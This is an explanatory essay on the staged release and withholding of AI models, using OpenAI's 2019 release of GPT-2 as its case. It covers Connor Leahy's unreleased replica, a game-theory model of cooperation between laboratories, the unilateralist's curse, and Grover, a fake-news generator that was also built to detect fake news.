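# Staged release of AI models: does withholding a model build a habit of thinking about safety before release?

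## What staged release is, and how GPT-2 was released

Staged release means making an artificial intelligence (AI) model available in steps, with time between them to study the effects. A developer might publish a small version first and larger ones later, or let a few organisations use a model before the public can. The first prominent case was GPT-2, a text-generating model that the AI laboratory OpenAI announced in February 2019 but did not publish in full until November. Some people think such delays are worthwhile even when the model is probably harmless, because they get developers used to asking about safety before release. Some critics object that withholding models hinders safety research and reduces developers' credibility. Others prefer iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive systems early and often so that society and the developer learn from real use.

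### Models, weights and what a developer can take back

A language model is a program that continues text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the OpenAI blog post that introduced the model. To write, GPT-2 takes an opening from the user, picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. On topics that the web covers heavily, such as Brexit, OpenAI judged about half of the samples reasonable. The model did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It could also translate, summarise and answer questions a little, without any training aimed at those tasks, because ordinary web pages contain examples of them.

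A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions, and they store what the model learns. Researchers also call them parameters and measure a model's size by how many it has. The full GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, describes a trained model as the code together with these numbers. Anyone who has both can run the model on their own machines, share copies, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new text. OpenAI had itself fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, and the model could then write reviews with a chosen star rating and product category.

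An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer can later take down the download page, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Crootof (2019), a law professor, calls this the Pandora's box problem in her essay *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, since a developer can always publish a withheld model later but cannot reverse its publication.

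With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's software query the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) notes that this lets the developer watch for risky use, cap the number of requests, and revoke a user's access. Once people have downloaded a model, misuse becomes hard to track and users can switch off its content filters.

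A developer that hosts its model can still lose control over who uses it and what outsiders learn about it. Users share passwords and screens, and outsiders worked out the sizes of OpenAI's later GPT-3 models by querying them. The developer also can't recall text its servers have already produced. If someone has used a hosted model to write spam emails, closing the account prevents further use but doesn't remove the emails already written. Hosting also limits outside researchers, who can usually only enter text and read the output.

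Neither arrangement prevents replication, where another group builds an equivalent of the withheld model. A developer controls only its own copy, and how useful that control is depends on how soon someone else can replicate the model.

### Four ways to stage a release

A developer can stage a release by *model size*, training several versions of the same design with different numbers of parameters and publishing the smallest first. The small version writes worse, so it is less useful to spammers, but outsiders can still examine it. However, reassuring findings about a small model are only indirect evidence about a large one.

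Staging by *audience* means releasing the same model to some people before others. If only selected organisations can use the model in the first stage, that stage is called a limited preview. The developer may choose organisations because they need access (for example, to study misuse) or because it trusts them. This gives the developer a good deal of power over who gets to check its work.

In staging by *feature*, a developer releases some functions of a system to the public before others. Solaiman's examples are hosted systems. The first GPT-3 API only answered queries, and a developer can later add functions such as fine-tuning to such an API. OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 as a hosted service and added API access seven months later.

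A developer can stage a release by time alone, holding back a finished model for a period and then opening it. Solaiman found no standard length for the wait. She thinks substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks, more often months, and sometimes years. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to offer hosted access first and publish the weights later, but someone leaked the weights twelve days in.

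Developers can stage a release by both model size and audience. In the summer of 2019, OpenAI was releasing progressively larger versions of GPT-2 to the public, while its research partners had the full model months before anyone else.

Withholding is the blunter option, in which the developer does not make a finished model available to the public, for a time or for good. Whether a case counts as withholding or as the first step of a staged release may depend on what the developer does next, and GPT-2 is an example of this ambiguity.

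Solaiman compared such choices by placing generative systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 on a gradient with six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement and perhaps some samples | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
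| Cloud-based or API | Use through other software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component (the training data may be missing) | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM, GPT-J |

Further down the table, outsiders can more easily audit and study a system, but the developer finds it harder to control the risks. The options further up leave more power with a few rich companies. Solaiman treats gating, which means admitting only approved users, as a separate decision that a developer can add to a hosted service or a download. Gating a download is unreliable because researchers pass files to colleagues, but she still counts it as a barrier.

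Staged release fits a little awkwardly in this scheme because it describes a process, while the other five levels describe how available a model is. The process may end at any level further down the list. Solaiman notes that GPT-2 would now count as downloadable. The end point matters a lot for safety. A developer that ends with hosted access can stop or reverse the release at any stage. But a developer that ends by publishing the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, has only one chance to decide about each version, because it can't recall weights once they are published.

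### GPT-2, February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 in a blog post and said there that it would not release the full model. It released a much smaller version, the code for generating text with it, and a technical paper. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again after six months but announced no schedule for further releases, so a reader in February had no particular reason to expect the full model.

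OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May, in an update to the same post. It defined the term as the gradual release of a family of models over time, and said the purpose was to let people assess the models, discuss what they meant for society, and evaluate the impact of each stage before the next. MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), described this as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance, which seems fair. People at OpenAI may have had the stages in mind all along, but they had not said so.

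| Date in 2019 | Parameters as first stated | Parameters as corrected | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | about a quarter |
| August | 762 million | 774 million | half |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | all |

There are two columns of sizes because OpenAI had miscounted, as it explained in the notes to its published code. People still use both sets of numbers for the same models.

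The May update also explained how OpenAI decided that the second model was safe enough to publish. OpenAI thought the risk of misuse was higher than for the smallest version but substantially lower than for the full one, and it believed that many other groups could already train something comparable. It also considered how easily different kinds of users could get coherent text from each size, how much human work the process still needed, how people were visibly using the model already released, the demand for good uses, and the advice of outside experts. OpenAI said it remained uncertain about some of these. It used no threshold or formula, so although outsiders could follow its reasoning, they could not have used it to predict the decision.

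Alongside the public release, OpenAI began what it called partnership-based sharing, giving the two larger versions to groups working on society's defences against such models. By August its four research partners were Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. With the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI also published a legal agreement that other organisations could reuse to share models with each other. It now planned to release the full version in a few months, unless a partner's findings or actual misuse of the August model gave it reason not to.

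OpenAI published the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 weights on 5 November 2019, and The Next Web reported it the same day in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI acknowledged that other developers had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its steps to give the community a "test case of a full staged release process". By then the delay was probably protecting the public from very little, and its remaining purpose was to show other developers how such a process could run.

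OpenAI also reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it said it could not be aware of every threat. This gives limited support to the view that GPT-2 was harmless, because the public had only had the smaller versions until the day of that report.

### The stated worry, and the custom it broke

OpenAI said in February that its reason was concern about people using large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It could imagine people using such systems to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). People did all of these things before 2019, but a machine that writes passable text would have made them cheaper by removing most of the labour. OpenAI pointed to similar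 falls in the cost of faking images, audio and video.

All of this was a forecast, as OpenAI neither had nor claimed to have a case of anyone misusing GPT-2. It also conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many organisations could publish an equivalent at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences, a more modest aim than keeping the technology secret. OpenAI also wanted to set an example for later, more dangerous systems. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that where no historical examples exist, somebody has to generate them.

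In many industries, a company could keep a new product to itself for nine months without attracting notice. But in 2019 much of machine learning was still organised as a science. Researchers, including those at companies, published at conferences, and their colleagues expected them to put the software online promptly. Shevlane explains that sharing a model lets other scientists check that it performs as its makers say, and then build on it. The drawback, according to Shevlane, was that powerful systems left the laboratory with "diplomatic immunity", meaning that people received them as objects of scientific knowledge and did not ask about hazards.

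OpenAI had warned in its Charter, a statement of principles published nearly a year earlier, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in the future. Crootof found that only a few of the many sets of ethical guidelines for AI that had appeared by October 2019 even acknowledged that there might be times to limit a release.

Some observers appreciated OpenAI's caution in releasing GPT-2. Others, Crootof records, accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention, or suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI".

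### What would make staged release a norm

That jibe is evidence of how norms work. A norm is a practice that members of a group follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. Openness was a norm in machine learning because researchers regularly shared their models, their colleagues expected them to, and people publicly ridiculed OpenAI when it stopped.

Staged release would need the same three marks:

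- A regular practice. Developers stage the release of models that might be dangerous, across several laboratories and over several years.
- An expectation. They do so partly because others in the field count on it, and they know that others count on it.
- A cost for breaking it. A developer that skips the stages loses something it cares about, such as its reputation, its recruits or its customers.

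Restricted releases alone are weak evidence of a habit of thinking about safety, because several laboratories could restrict their models in the same year for unrelated reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property alongside misuse as reasons for developers to hold back parts of a system. A company that wants to charge for each request will keep its weights private whether or not it worries about phishing, so outsiders cannot tell its motive from its behaviour. Crootof calls this the pretext problem. She proposes that developers be open about what a system can do and why they are restricting it, so that others can judge their reasons and criticise the weak ones.

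Some kinds of evidence can separate a norm from a coincidence. A restriction that loses the developer money or prestige is stronger evidence of a norm than one that suits its business. It also helps if the developer cites other laboratories' conduct as a reason. The most informative evidence is how others react when a developer departs from the practice. Crootof points out that every norm gets only limited compliance, so one developer publishing everything at once does not refute a norm, though it would come much closer to doing so if nobody objected.

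In October 2019 Crootof described OpenAI as a "norm entrepreneur", meaning an actor that tries to start a new norm, and noted that there was still no agreement on what AI researchers owed the public when they published. Beyond restricted releases, she hoped that researchers would imagine how their work could go wrong so regularly that it became second nature. This is close to what people in other hazardous fields call a safety culture, the shared habits by which an organisation looks for hazards before acting, even when nobody requires it. A norm of staged release and a safety culture can each exist without the other. One laboratory might go through the stages as a formality and learn nothing in between, while another might study its model carefully and then publish the weights all at once.

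The argument that withholding a safe model can make developers more careful with a later dangerous one depends on three claims that people often confuse. The first is that laboratories restrict releases, which anyone can check against what they have published. The second is that they do so to follow a norm, and testing this requires evidence about their reasons and about what happens to laboratories that don't restrict releases.

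The third claim, that restricting releases makes developers think harder about safety, is by far the hardest to establish. Developers now document more of their safety work than OpenAI did in 2019. Many publish a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and some have a frontier safety framework, a written policy that specifies the safeguards required for dangerous capabilities. These documents can show that a developer did safety work before a release, but it is hard to tell from them whether the developer would have done less if nobody had ever withheld a model.

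GPT-2 is a good case for studying this question because the model was probably safe. If it was, keeping it from spammers had little direct benefit, and the decision looks like a false alarm. Any larger benefit must have come from what people did during the nine months before full release, or from what developers did with later models.

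## The case for withholding a model that is probably safe

Some of OpenAI's supporters thought GPT-2 was probably harmless but wanted the company to withhold it anyway, as practice for a more dangerous model. According to *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, people in AI policy mostly welcomed the decision as a start on publication norms, even if GPT-2 wasn't especially risky, while many machine-learning researchers were critical.

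### The argument in four steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers will eventually build models that can do serious harm once they are released.
2. A research field takes years to change its customs about publishing.
3. If developers first try to delay a release when the model is dangerous, they will be too late to do it well.
4. So they should practise on a model that is probably safe, where a mistake costs little.

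OpenAI staff made a version of this argument in interviews with Shevlane, who quotes them under pseudonyms. "Cameron", a senior member, said the company withheld GPT-2 partly because of possible misuse and partly as "a symbolic thing". He expected progress to keep speeding up. He thought that if OpenAI didn't start changing publication norms while doing so still seemed "a big joke", the field would not be ready to change them five years later, when it mattered. "Robin", from the policy team, also said there was "some symbolism" in the decision.

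The worry about misuse also seems to have been real. Cameron remembered colleagues telling him not to release the model before the American elections of November 2018. A month or two after the elections, he generated fake news about Brexit on his laptop, and the quality alarmed him. He also said that he and others at OpenAI were confused about how much to worry. "Probably safe" therefore describes how GPT-2 looks in hindsight better than how people at OpenAI saw it at the time.

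In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), Stanford student Eric Zelikman also defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. He wanted the field to develop expectations and guidelines on "lower-consequence examples" before it faced harder ones, and he called GPT-2 "a good toy example". He expected someone to replicate the model within a few months, so his case didn't depend on keeping it secret. He also hoped that a refusal to publish would prompt legislators to act. He thought it was better for OpenAI to simply refuse than to promise to publish once better laws were in place, because such a promise would sound like a threat.

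In 2019 the claim that dangerous models were coming was a forecast, and the argument for withholding depends on that forecast being right. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later became warier of relying on such forecasts. In a retrospective excerpted in *GPT2, Five Years On* (2024), he recommends pushing a few ideas that look good in every future over policies designed around one confident forecast of risk. He is criticising government measures such as licences for AI developers, so he isn't disowning what OpenAI did in 2019. But his advice suggests that a fair test for withholding is whether it would still be worthwhile if the dangerous model never arrived. A delay of a few months on one model might pass that test, but long delays on every model probably wouldn't.

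The customs of a research field probably change slowly. Shevlane counts more than 1,000 papers at one major conference in 2020, from nearly 500 organisations. Over half the papers at such conferences normally come from universities, which have little power to stop a researcher from publishing. Nobody can order such a field to change, so a new custom has to spread by example and persuasion.

Developers can't wait for a dangerous model to arrive before they think about withholding, partly because they can't recall published weights. Crootof adds that political and market incentives favour immediate, concrete benefits over distant, diffuse risks, and a developer with a valuable new model feels those incentives most strongly. She therefore wants the field to agree on principles before a hard case arises. For this purpose, it did not matter to her whether GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold,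 because the decision to withhold it had started a conversation across disciplines about when to restrict research.

Crootof found OpenAI's reasoning too narrow because the company had concentrated on deliberate misuse and bias. She wanted researchers to consider accidents and slow social effects too, and to ask who might get hurt, how badly, how soon, and whether anyone could reverse the damage. They should also count the benefits people lose when a developer doesn't publish. She left open who should weigh the harms and benefits, but suggested it might be a research team, its institution, an independent board or a government. Researchers in nuclear science, the life sciences and cryptography had argued over the same questions for years, and she thought AI researchers could borrow from them. She proposed a norm of asking these questions, and a developer could follow it faithfully and still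 publish most of its models in full.

I expect a sceptic to press hardest on whether a custom can restrain developers at all. Drug companies, like AI companies, gain from being early to market. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that regulation, legal liability, the market and the industry's own rules together stop drug companies from competing by cutting safety below a minimum. They also note that self-regulation has a better reputation in American nuclear power than in the chemical industry, possibly because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose real penalties. This suggests that a custom is fragile when nothing else enforces it. But AI had almost no regulation of its own in 2019. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, thought good rules would be hard to write, since regulators would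 need a detailed understanding of the technology and companies could move abroad. For a developer making a decision that year, the realistic alternative to a weak custom was probably no restraint at all.

### Connor Leahy's unpublished copy

This argument most clearly changed the behaviour of Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany who set out to copy GPT-2. He told Shevlane that he distrusted authority and assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of corporate greed. OpenAI's secrecy also made the project more attractive, because building something scary seemed cooler to him. He estimated that OpenAI's published code was about 80% of what he needed. A Google programme for researchers gave him free computing power, which he valued at around $43,000. The work took him roughly 200 hours.

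Leahy announced his plan on 6 June 2019 in a long blog post in which he asked readers to talk him out of it. In a technical companion piece, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he said he would publish the full-size model on 1 July unless someone showed him a convincing reason not to. The blog post spread well beyond AI researchers, to cryptocurrency enthusiasts and a Spanish website about motherhood, and he thought most of the people who replied wanted him to go ahead.

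Leahy had also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a video call with Clark and some of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI's blog post had, and mentioned Russian disinformation on social media during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy liked the people and came away somewhat more worried about the harms, but he still meant to publish.

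Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris conceded that releasing the model would probably not do much direct harm. He thought software that made babble easier to produce was a small danger compared with far more powerful future systems, but he worried that laboratories would one day rush those systems out before making them safe. He saw the staged release of GPT-2 as an early step towards a norm of caution, which Leahy's release would undercut.

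Leahy changed his mind at once. He told Shevlane that he did not want to be the "famous case" of the first person to break the norm. He had come to think the existing custom was "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and that he had been part of the problem. On 13 June, a week after his announcement, he posted that he would not release the model.

The copy of GPT-2 that Leahy decided not to release was not very good. He published a comparison of the two models in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* (2019). The scores measure how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. On a set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored about 19 and his copy about 44. On LAMBADA, a test that requires a model to use the context of a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his copy 109. According to Zelikman's essay in The Gradient, the best LAMBADA result before GPT-2 was 99, which was also better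 than the copy's score. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

So a cynic can say that he gave up nothing, because publishing would have shown that the model performed poorly, and refusing on principle was more dignified. The scores and the reversal appeared on the same day, so it is hard to tell how much the poor results made the decision easier.

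Leahy replied that the strength of the model did not affect his main argument, and I think he is mostly right. Shlegeris had already granted that even the real GPT-2 was not very dangerous. If withholding a model is valuable because of the precedent it sets, it is still valuable when the model turns out to be weak. Leahy also gave up more than the objection implies. He thought he had found the faults in his training setup and could easily fix them, and he was tempted to continue, but he stopped. He also believed that someone could save a good deal of computing by starting from his copy, so publishing it might have helped others build a better one.

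The objection still has some force, though. Leahy gave up little by withholding his model, so his decision is weak evidence of what he would do with a model that worked and that people wanted to buy. He also already greatly admired Shlegeris's institute, so he was unusually receptive to Shlegeris's argument. Two graduate students at Brown University published a full-size copy that August without consulting OpenAI's policy team, and nobody had made Shlegeris's argument to every student who could do the same.

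Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a research group that trains and publishes large language models. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* cites Leahy's writing to support its argument that delaying releases does not solve the problem of attacks on public knowledge. It argues that a tiny share of bad actors will do nearly all the damage, and that well-funded groups are acquiring the technology anyway. This argument is about direct harm, whereas Shlegeris had persuaded Leahy on other grounds. Still, whatever its reasons, a group that publishes large models as a matter of policy does little to build a custom of delaying release.

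### How one delay could change later ones

Setting a precedent could work in several ways, and some of them are more plausible than others.

The simplest argument for withholding a model that is probably safe is that it lets developers rehearse for a dangerous one. A 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, by academics and OpenAI staff, asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication and left the question open. One co-author told Shevlane that on publication norms "talk is cheap", and that doing something is harder. A real delay forces a developer to decide which outsiders get the model, on what legal terms, and what finding would change the plan. It can also prompt other organisations to look at their own procedures. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include the large laboratories, held a dinner for researchers and managers. The guests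 couldn't agree on whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. But one guest, who had recently designed a major laboratory's process for reviewing papers, left keen to look into adding such a check. This is close to the change in thinking that supporters of withholding hope for, although Shevlane does not report whether the laboratory added the check.

Leahy cared more about ridicule. He wanted researchers who weren't sure how dangerous their work was to be able to say so and take some time without being mocked. One researcher, for example, noted that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 and added, "So it's dangerous now." Shevlane explains that warnings irritate scientists because a powerful new capability earns credit as well as creating risk, so when a laboratory warns about its own model, colleagues hear a boast. If several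 laboratories delay models and admit that they are unsure, the next one to do so should sound less self-important. Withholding a model that turns out to be harmless may even serve this purpose better, because it establishes that a developer can be wrong about a danger without disgrace.

A precedent might also shift the burden of proof. In 2019 a researcher who published a model did not have to explain why it was safe, while one who held back had to explain the danger. Danger is hard to show because progress in AI usually comes in small steps, as Shevlane points out, and each model is only a little stronger than one that is already public. A field that demands proof of a new danger can therefore keep releasing stronger models without ever identifying one that went too far. Askell and colleagues put the burden on the developer. They say responsible development includes being willing to delay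 a system "until it has been established that it does not pose a risk". Applied strictly, this would stop almost every release, since nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is harmless. Crootof warns that such a strong precautionary rule would paralyse useful work. A milder version, which requires the developer to look for problems and publish what it finds, seems more workable, and a developer can practise it on any model.

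The last effect is on press coverage. Cameron told Shevlane that companies could once present a new AI system as pure good news, and that OpenAI had made "a loud enough noise" about the dangers to change this. A company that releases a risky model now has to expect critical stories, even if its managers don't care about norms. This is probably the fastest of the four effects. It is also the easiest pressure to satisfy without being careful, and in one case it changed only how a model was publicised. The two Brown students used Google's free computing programme for their copy of GPT-2, and one of them told Shevlane that the people running it were happy to help but asked them to release the model quietly, because they wanted to avoid a story about Google handing out dangerous computing power.

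### When delay depends on other laboratories

Ridicule and press coverage matter because a developer's best choice depends on what it expects its competitors to do. Askell and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. A company that skimps on safety can move faster, which gives its rivals a reason to skimp too. If they all do, they may end up in the same order as before, with riskier products. Askell and colleagues assume that being first is an advantage, but they concede that it isn't always, since a company that arrives later can learn from the leader's mistakes.

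Their model has two companies that each either cooperate or defect. A company should cooperate when doing so has a higher expected value than defecting, given its estimate of what the other will do. In the illustrative version below, cooperating means delaying a release to test the AI model. The numbers are invented and stand for how good each outcome is for Laboratory A, and *r* is how much a laboratory loses from being ridiculed when it delays.

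| | Laboratory B delays | Laboratory B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A delays | 4 − *r* | 0 − *r* |
| Laboratory A rushes | 3 | 2 |

Suppose A thinks that B will delay with probability *p*. If A delays, it can expect 4*p* − *r*. If it rushes, it can expect 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which comes to 2 + *p*. Delay is the better choice when 4*p* − *r* is greater than 2 + *p*, and this simplifies to

*p* > (2 + *r*) / 3

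With *r* at 0.6, A should delay only if it is more than 87% confident that B will too. If the ridicule disappears, the threshold falls to 67%, which still requires A to think B twice as likely to delay as to rush. Bad press for laboratories that rush would lower the threshold further, to 47% if it reduced a rusher's payoff by 0.6 and nobody ridiculed delay.

If ridicule is severe enough that *r* reaches 1, A should rush whatever B does, so no amount of confidence in B is enough to justify delay. As long as *r* stays below 2, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each laboratory has reason to rush even though both would prefer a world where both delay to one where both rush. With *r* below 1, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same. Askell and colleagues note that stag hunts are easier to solve, because raising trust can be enough.

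Delaying a harmless model might therefore help by raising *p*, because laboratories that see OpenAI hold back once may think it more likely to do so again. Askell and colleagues argue that companies build this kind of trust by being open about their intentions and actions, and that each sign of trust or betrayal invites more of the same. Companies also interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round because they can reward and punish one another later.

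I am not sure how far the trust carries over. The delay hurt OpenAI mainly by exposing it to mockery. Cameron said the company had known the reception would be awful, but it had no GPT-2 customers to lose. A rival could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would delay again when little money was at stake, without concluding anything about a product worth billions. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that their model assumes each company understands what the other is doing. In practice, a competitor may be unable to tell whether a laboratory is delaying for safety or because its product isn't ready.

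### The unilateralist's curse

A delay might fail even without competition. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want only the common good, and any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. They show that if each person acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, which they call the unilateralist's curse.

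A model becomes public if any one group that has it decides to publish. Suppose that ten groups have each built the same harmful model, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. That leaves about a 65% chance that the model is released, even though every group means well. The most optimistic group effectively decides for everyone, and the chance of release rises with the number of groups.

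Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. For a researcher with a copy of a withheld model, this could mean taking seriously that others who could publish it have chosen not to, and considering that one's own confidence might be mistaken. Leahy eventually did something similar. He still disagreed with OpenAI about how dangerous GPT-2 was, but he stopped treating his own view as enough reason for release.

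OpenAI acted alone in breaking with a field that expected openness, so one could object that it was the unilateralist. But when one group withholds a model, the others remain free to publish theirs, whereas a single publication settles the matter for all of them. The curse therefore supports a habit of deference on release decisions in particular. It doesn't support deferring on a model that everyone agrees is harmless, where conformity only delays the benefits. A case like GPT-2 falls in between, because the groups disagreed and none of them could be sure.

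### Weighing a delay now against a danger later

A simple inequality shows what the argument needs. A developer should withhold a model if

*H* + *D* × *L* > *C*

where *H* is the direct harm that the delay prevents and *C* is the cost of the delay, including the research and products that people have to do without. *L* is the harm that a later, dangerous model would do if its developer released it. *D* is the change in the chance that the developer holds that later model back, as a result of today's decision.

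For a model that is probably safe, *H* is small and usually less than *C*. Any case for withholding the model then has to come from *D* × *L*. An example, again with invented values, is a direct harm of 1, a cost of 5 and a later harm of 1,000.

| Effect of today's delay on the chance of holding back the later model (*D*) | *H* + *D* × *L* | Decision when *C* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 percentage point | 11 | Withhold |
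| No change | 1 | Release |
| Falls by 1 percentage point | −9 | Release |

The break-even point is a rise of 0.4 of a percentage point. If the later harm is 10,000 instead, a rise of 0.04 of a point is enough. The argument therefore appeals to people who expect very dangerous models, since almost any improvement in later behaviour would justify a few months without GPT-2. But a large *L* magnifies a bad effect just as much. If the delay makes developers even slightly less likely to hold back the dangerous model, for instance because they learn from a false alarm to ignore warnings, withholding the safe model was a serious mistake. As the future danger grows, whether *D* is positive or negative matters more and its size matters less.

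Nobody can measure *D* to within half a percentage point. A supporter who assumes that it is positive can justify withholding any model, however harmless, by imagining a bad enough successor, and an opponent who assumes the opposite can justify releasing anything. The inequality is useful mainly because it shows which facts would change the answer, namely how developers behaved after earlier delays.

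*L* should also be reduced, because holding back a dangerous model doesn't prevent the harm that would occur if someone else released an equivalent. If replication would cause half of the damage anyway, only the other half should count. Developers also respond differently to seeing a model withheld. The withholding of GPT-2 might have made a company with lawyers and a policy team more cautious, but annoyed a university group into publishing sooner. If one group that can build the dangerous model will publish it regardless, greater care among all the others would only delay the harm.

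## The case that withholding harms safety work and credibility

Many critics of OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 were also worried about misuse. They thought researchers needed the full model to build defences against misuse, and that people who were warned about a harmless model would learn to ignore later warnings. A delay does more harm than OpenAI assumed if researchers lose useful time. If people learn to ignore warnings, *D*, the effect of today's delay on the chance that a developer holds back a later dangerous model, could be negative.

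### Grover, a fake-news generator built for defence

The best evidence for giving researchers access came in May 2019 from *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The paper presented Grover, a model that writes fake news articles and can also be adapted to detect them. The researchers wanted to work out how propagandists would use a text generator before any of them did.

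Grover treats a news article as a set of fields: the website, date, authors, headline and body. The team varied the order of the fields during training, so the model learned to generate any field from the others. A propagandist could give it an anti-vaccine headline and the name of a respected newspaper, get an article in that newspaper's style, and then use Grover to generate an author and improve the headline. GPT-2 offers much less control, since its user can only write an opening and hope the text stays on topic. The largest Grover had 1.5 billion parameters, like the full GPT-2, and was trained on 120 gigabytes of news. Training took two weeks and cost about $25,000.

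The Grover team paid online workers to rate 100 articles of each of four kinds: real news, human propaganda, and Grover's version of each. On overall trustworthiness, the human propaganda averaged 2.19 out of 3 and Grover's rewrites averaged 2.42. Grover's ordinary news scored lower than real news. The workers judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is mostly a matter of style, so we can't tell from the scores whether more readers would have believed Grover's version of the propaganda.

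To make a detector, the team added a final layer to Grover that labels an article as human or machine. They trained it on 5,000 articles of each kind and tested it on 8,000 others. The largest detector was right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zellers and colleagues reported 73% accuracy for the best existing detectors.

Some of that gap is due to size, because the rival detectors were much smaller than the largest Grover. Here is how detectors of roughly equal size (about 350 million parameters) did against the largest Grover's articles:

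| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grover | 80% |
| GPT-2 | 70% |
| BERT, a Google language model | 68% |

So Grover had an advantage of about ten points that size doesn't explain. The likely reason is how these models choose words. Grover picks each word from only the most likely candidates, for example those that together make up 96% of the probability, because without this cut-off its text drifts further from normal English as it goes on. But people do use words outside the cut-off. If a human writer has a 96% chance of staying inside it at each word, the chance of staying inside it for 100 words is 0.96 to the power of 100, or about 2%. A long article with no unlikely words is therefore suspicious. Which words count as unlikely depends on the generator's own estimates, which a detector built from the same model can best reproduce.

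Zellers's team concluded that defenders would have little recourse if developers kept their generators private, which is a good argument for access. Zellers told Shevlane that not releasing such models was the biggest danger, because researchers would then have no answer when an attacker built a better one.

Before building Grover, Zellers's group asked OpenAI for GPT-2. By his account, OpenAI offered a demonstration of one of the smaller versions, without the weights or any way to change how the model picked its words. OpenAI's method of picking words produced text that was easy to detect, and the group wanted to study a harder case, so it built Grover. The two Brown students who later published a full-size copy of GPT-2 had also wanted to study the original and could not get it. OpenAI's limits on research access therefore helped produce the copies that weakened its control.

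OpenAI could not easily do all this research itself, either. "Cameron", the senior member Shevlane interviewed, recalled that a colleague had alarmed him in April 2019 by pointing out that they were "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions about release.

### Why publication may help attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* when publishing research reduces misuse. Publication helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway or could not use it. It helps defenders only if a defence exists and people can afford to adopt it. People gain most when they have the skill to use the research but not to produce it. Publishing a model's weights also helps people who could never have paid to train it.

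Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed their ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", the security field's term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics replied with the field's argument for openness, which is that attackers will find the flaw anyway and defenders need to know about it. Disclosure works well for software because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically.

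Disclosing a weakness helps less when the weakness is hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key. People who misuse text generators exploit human habits that are even harder to replace. Shevlane and Dafoe give the similar example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited our habit of recognising people by their voices, which is far too useful to give up. If readers protect themselves by distrusting everything they read online, they will distrust true reports as well.

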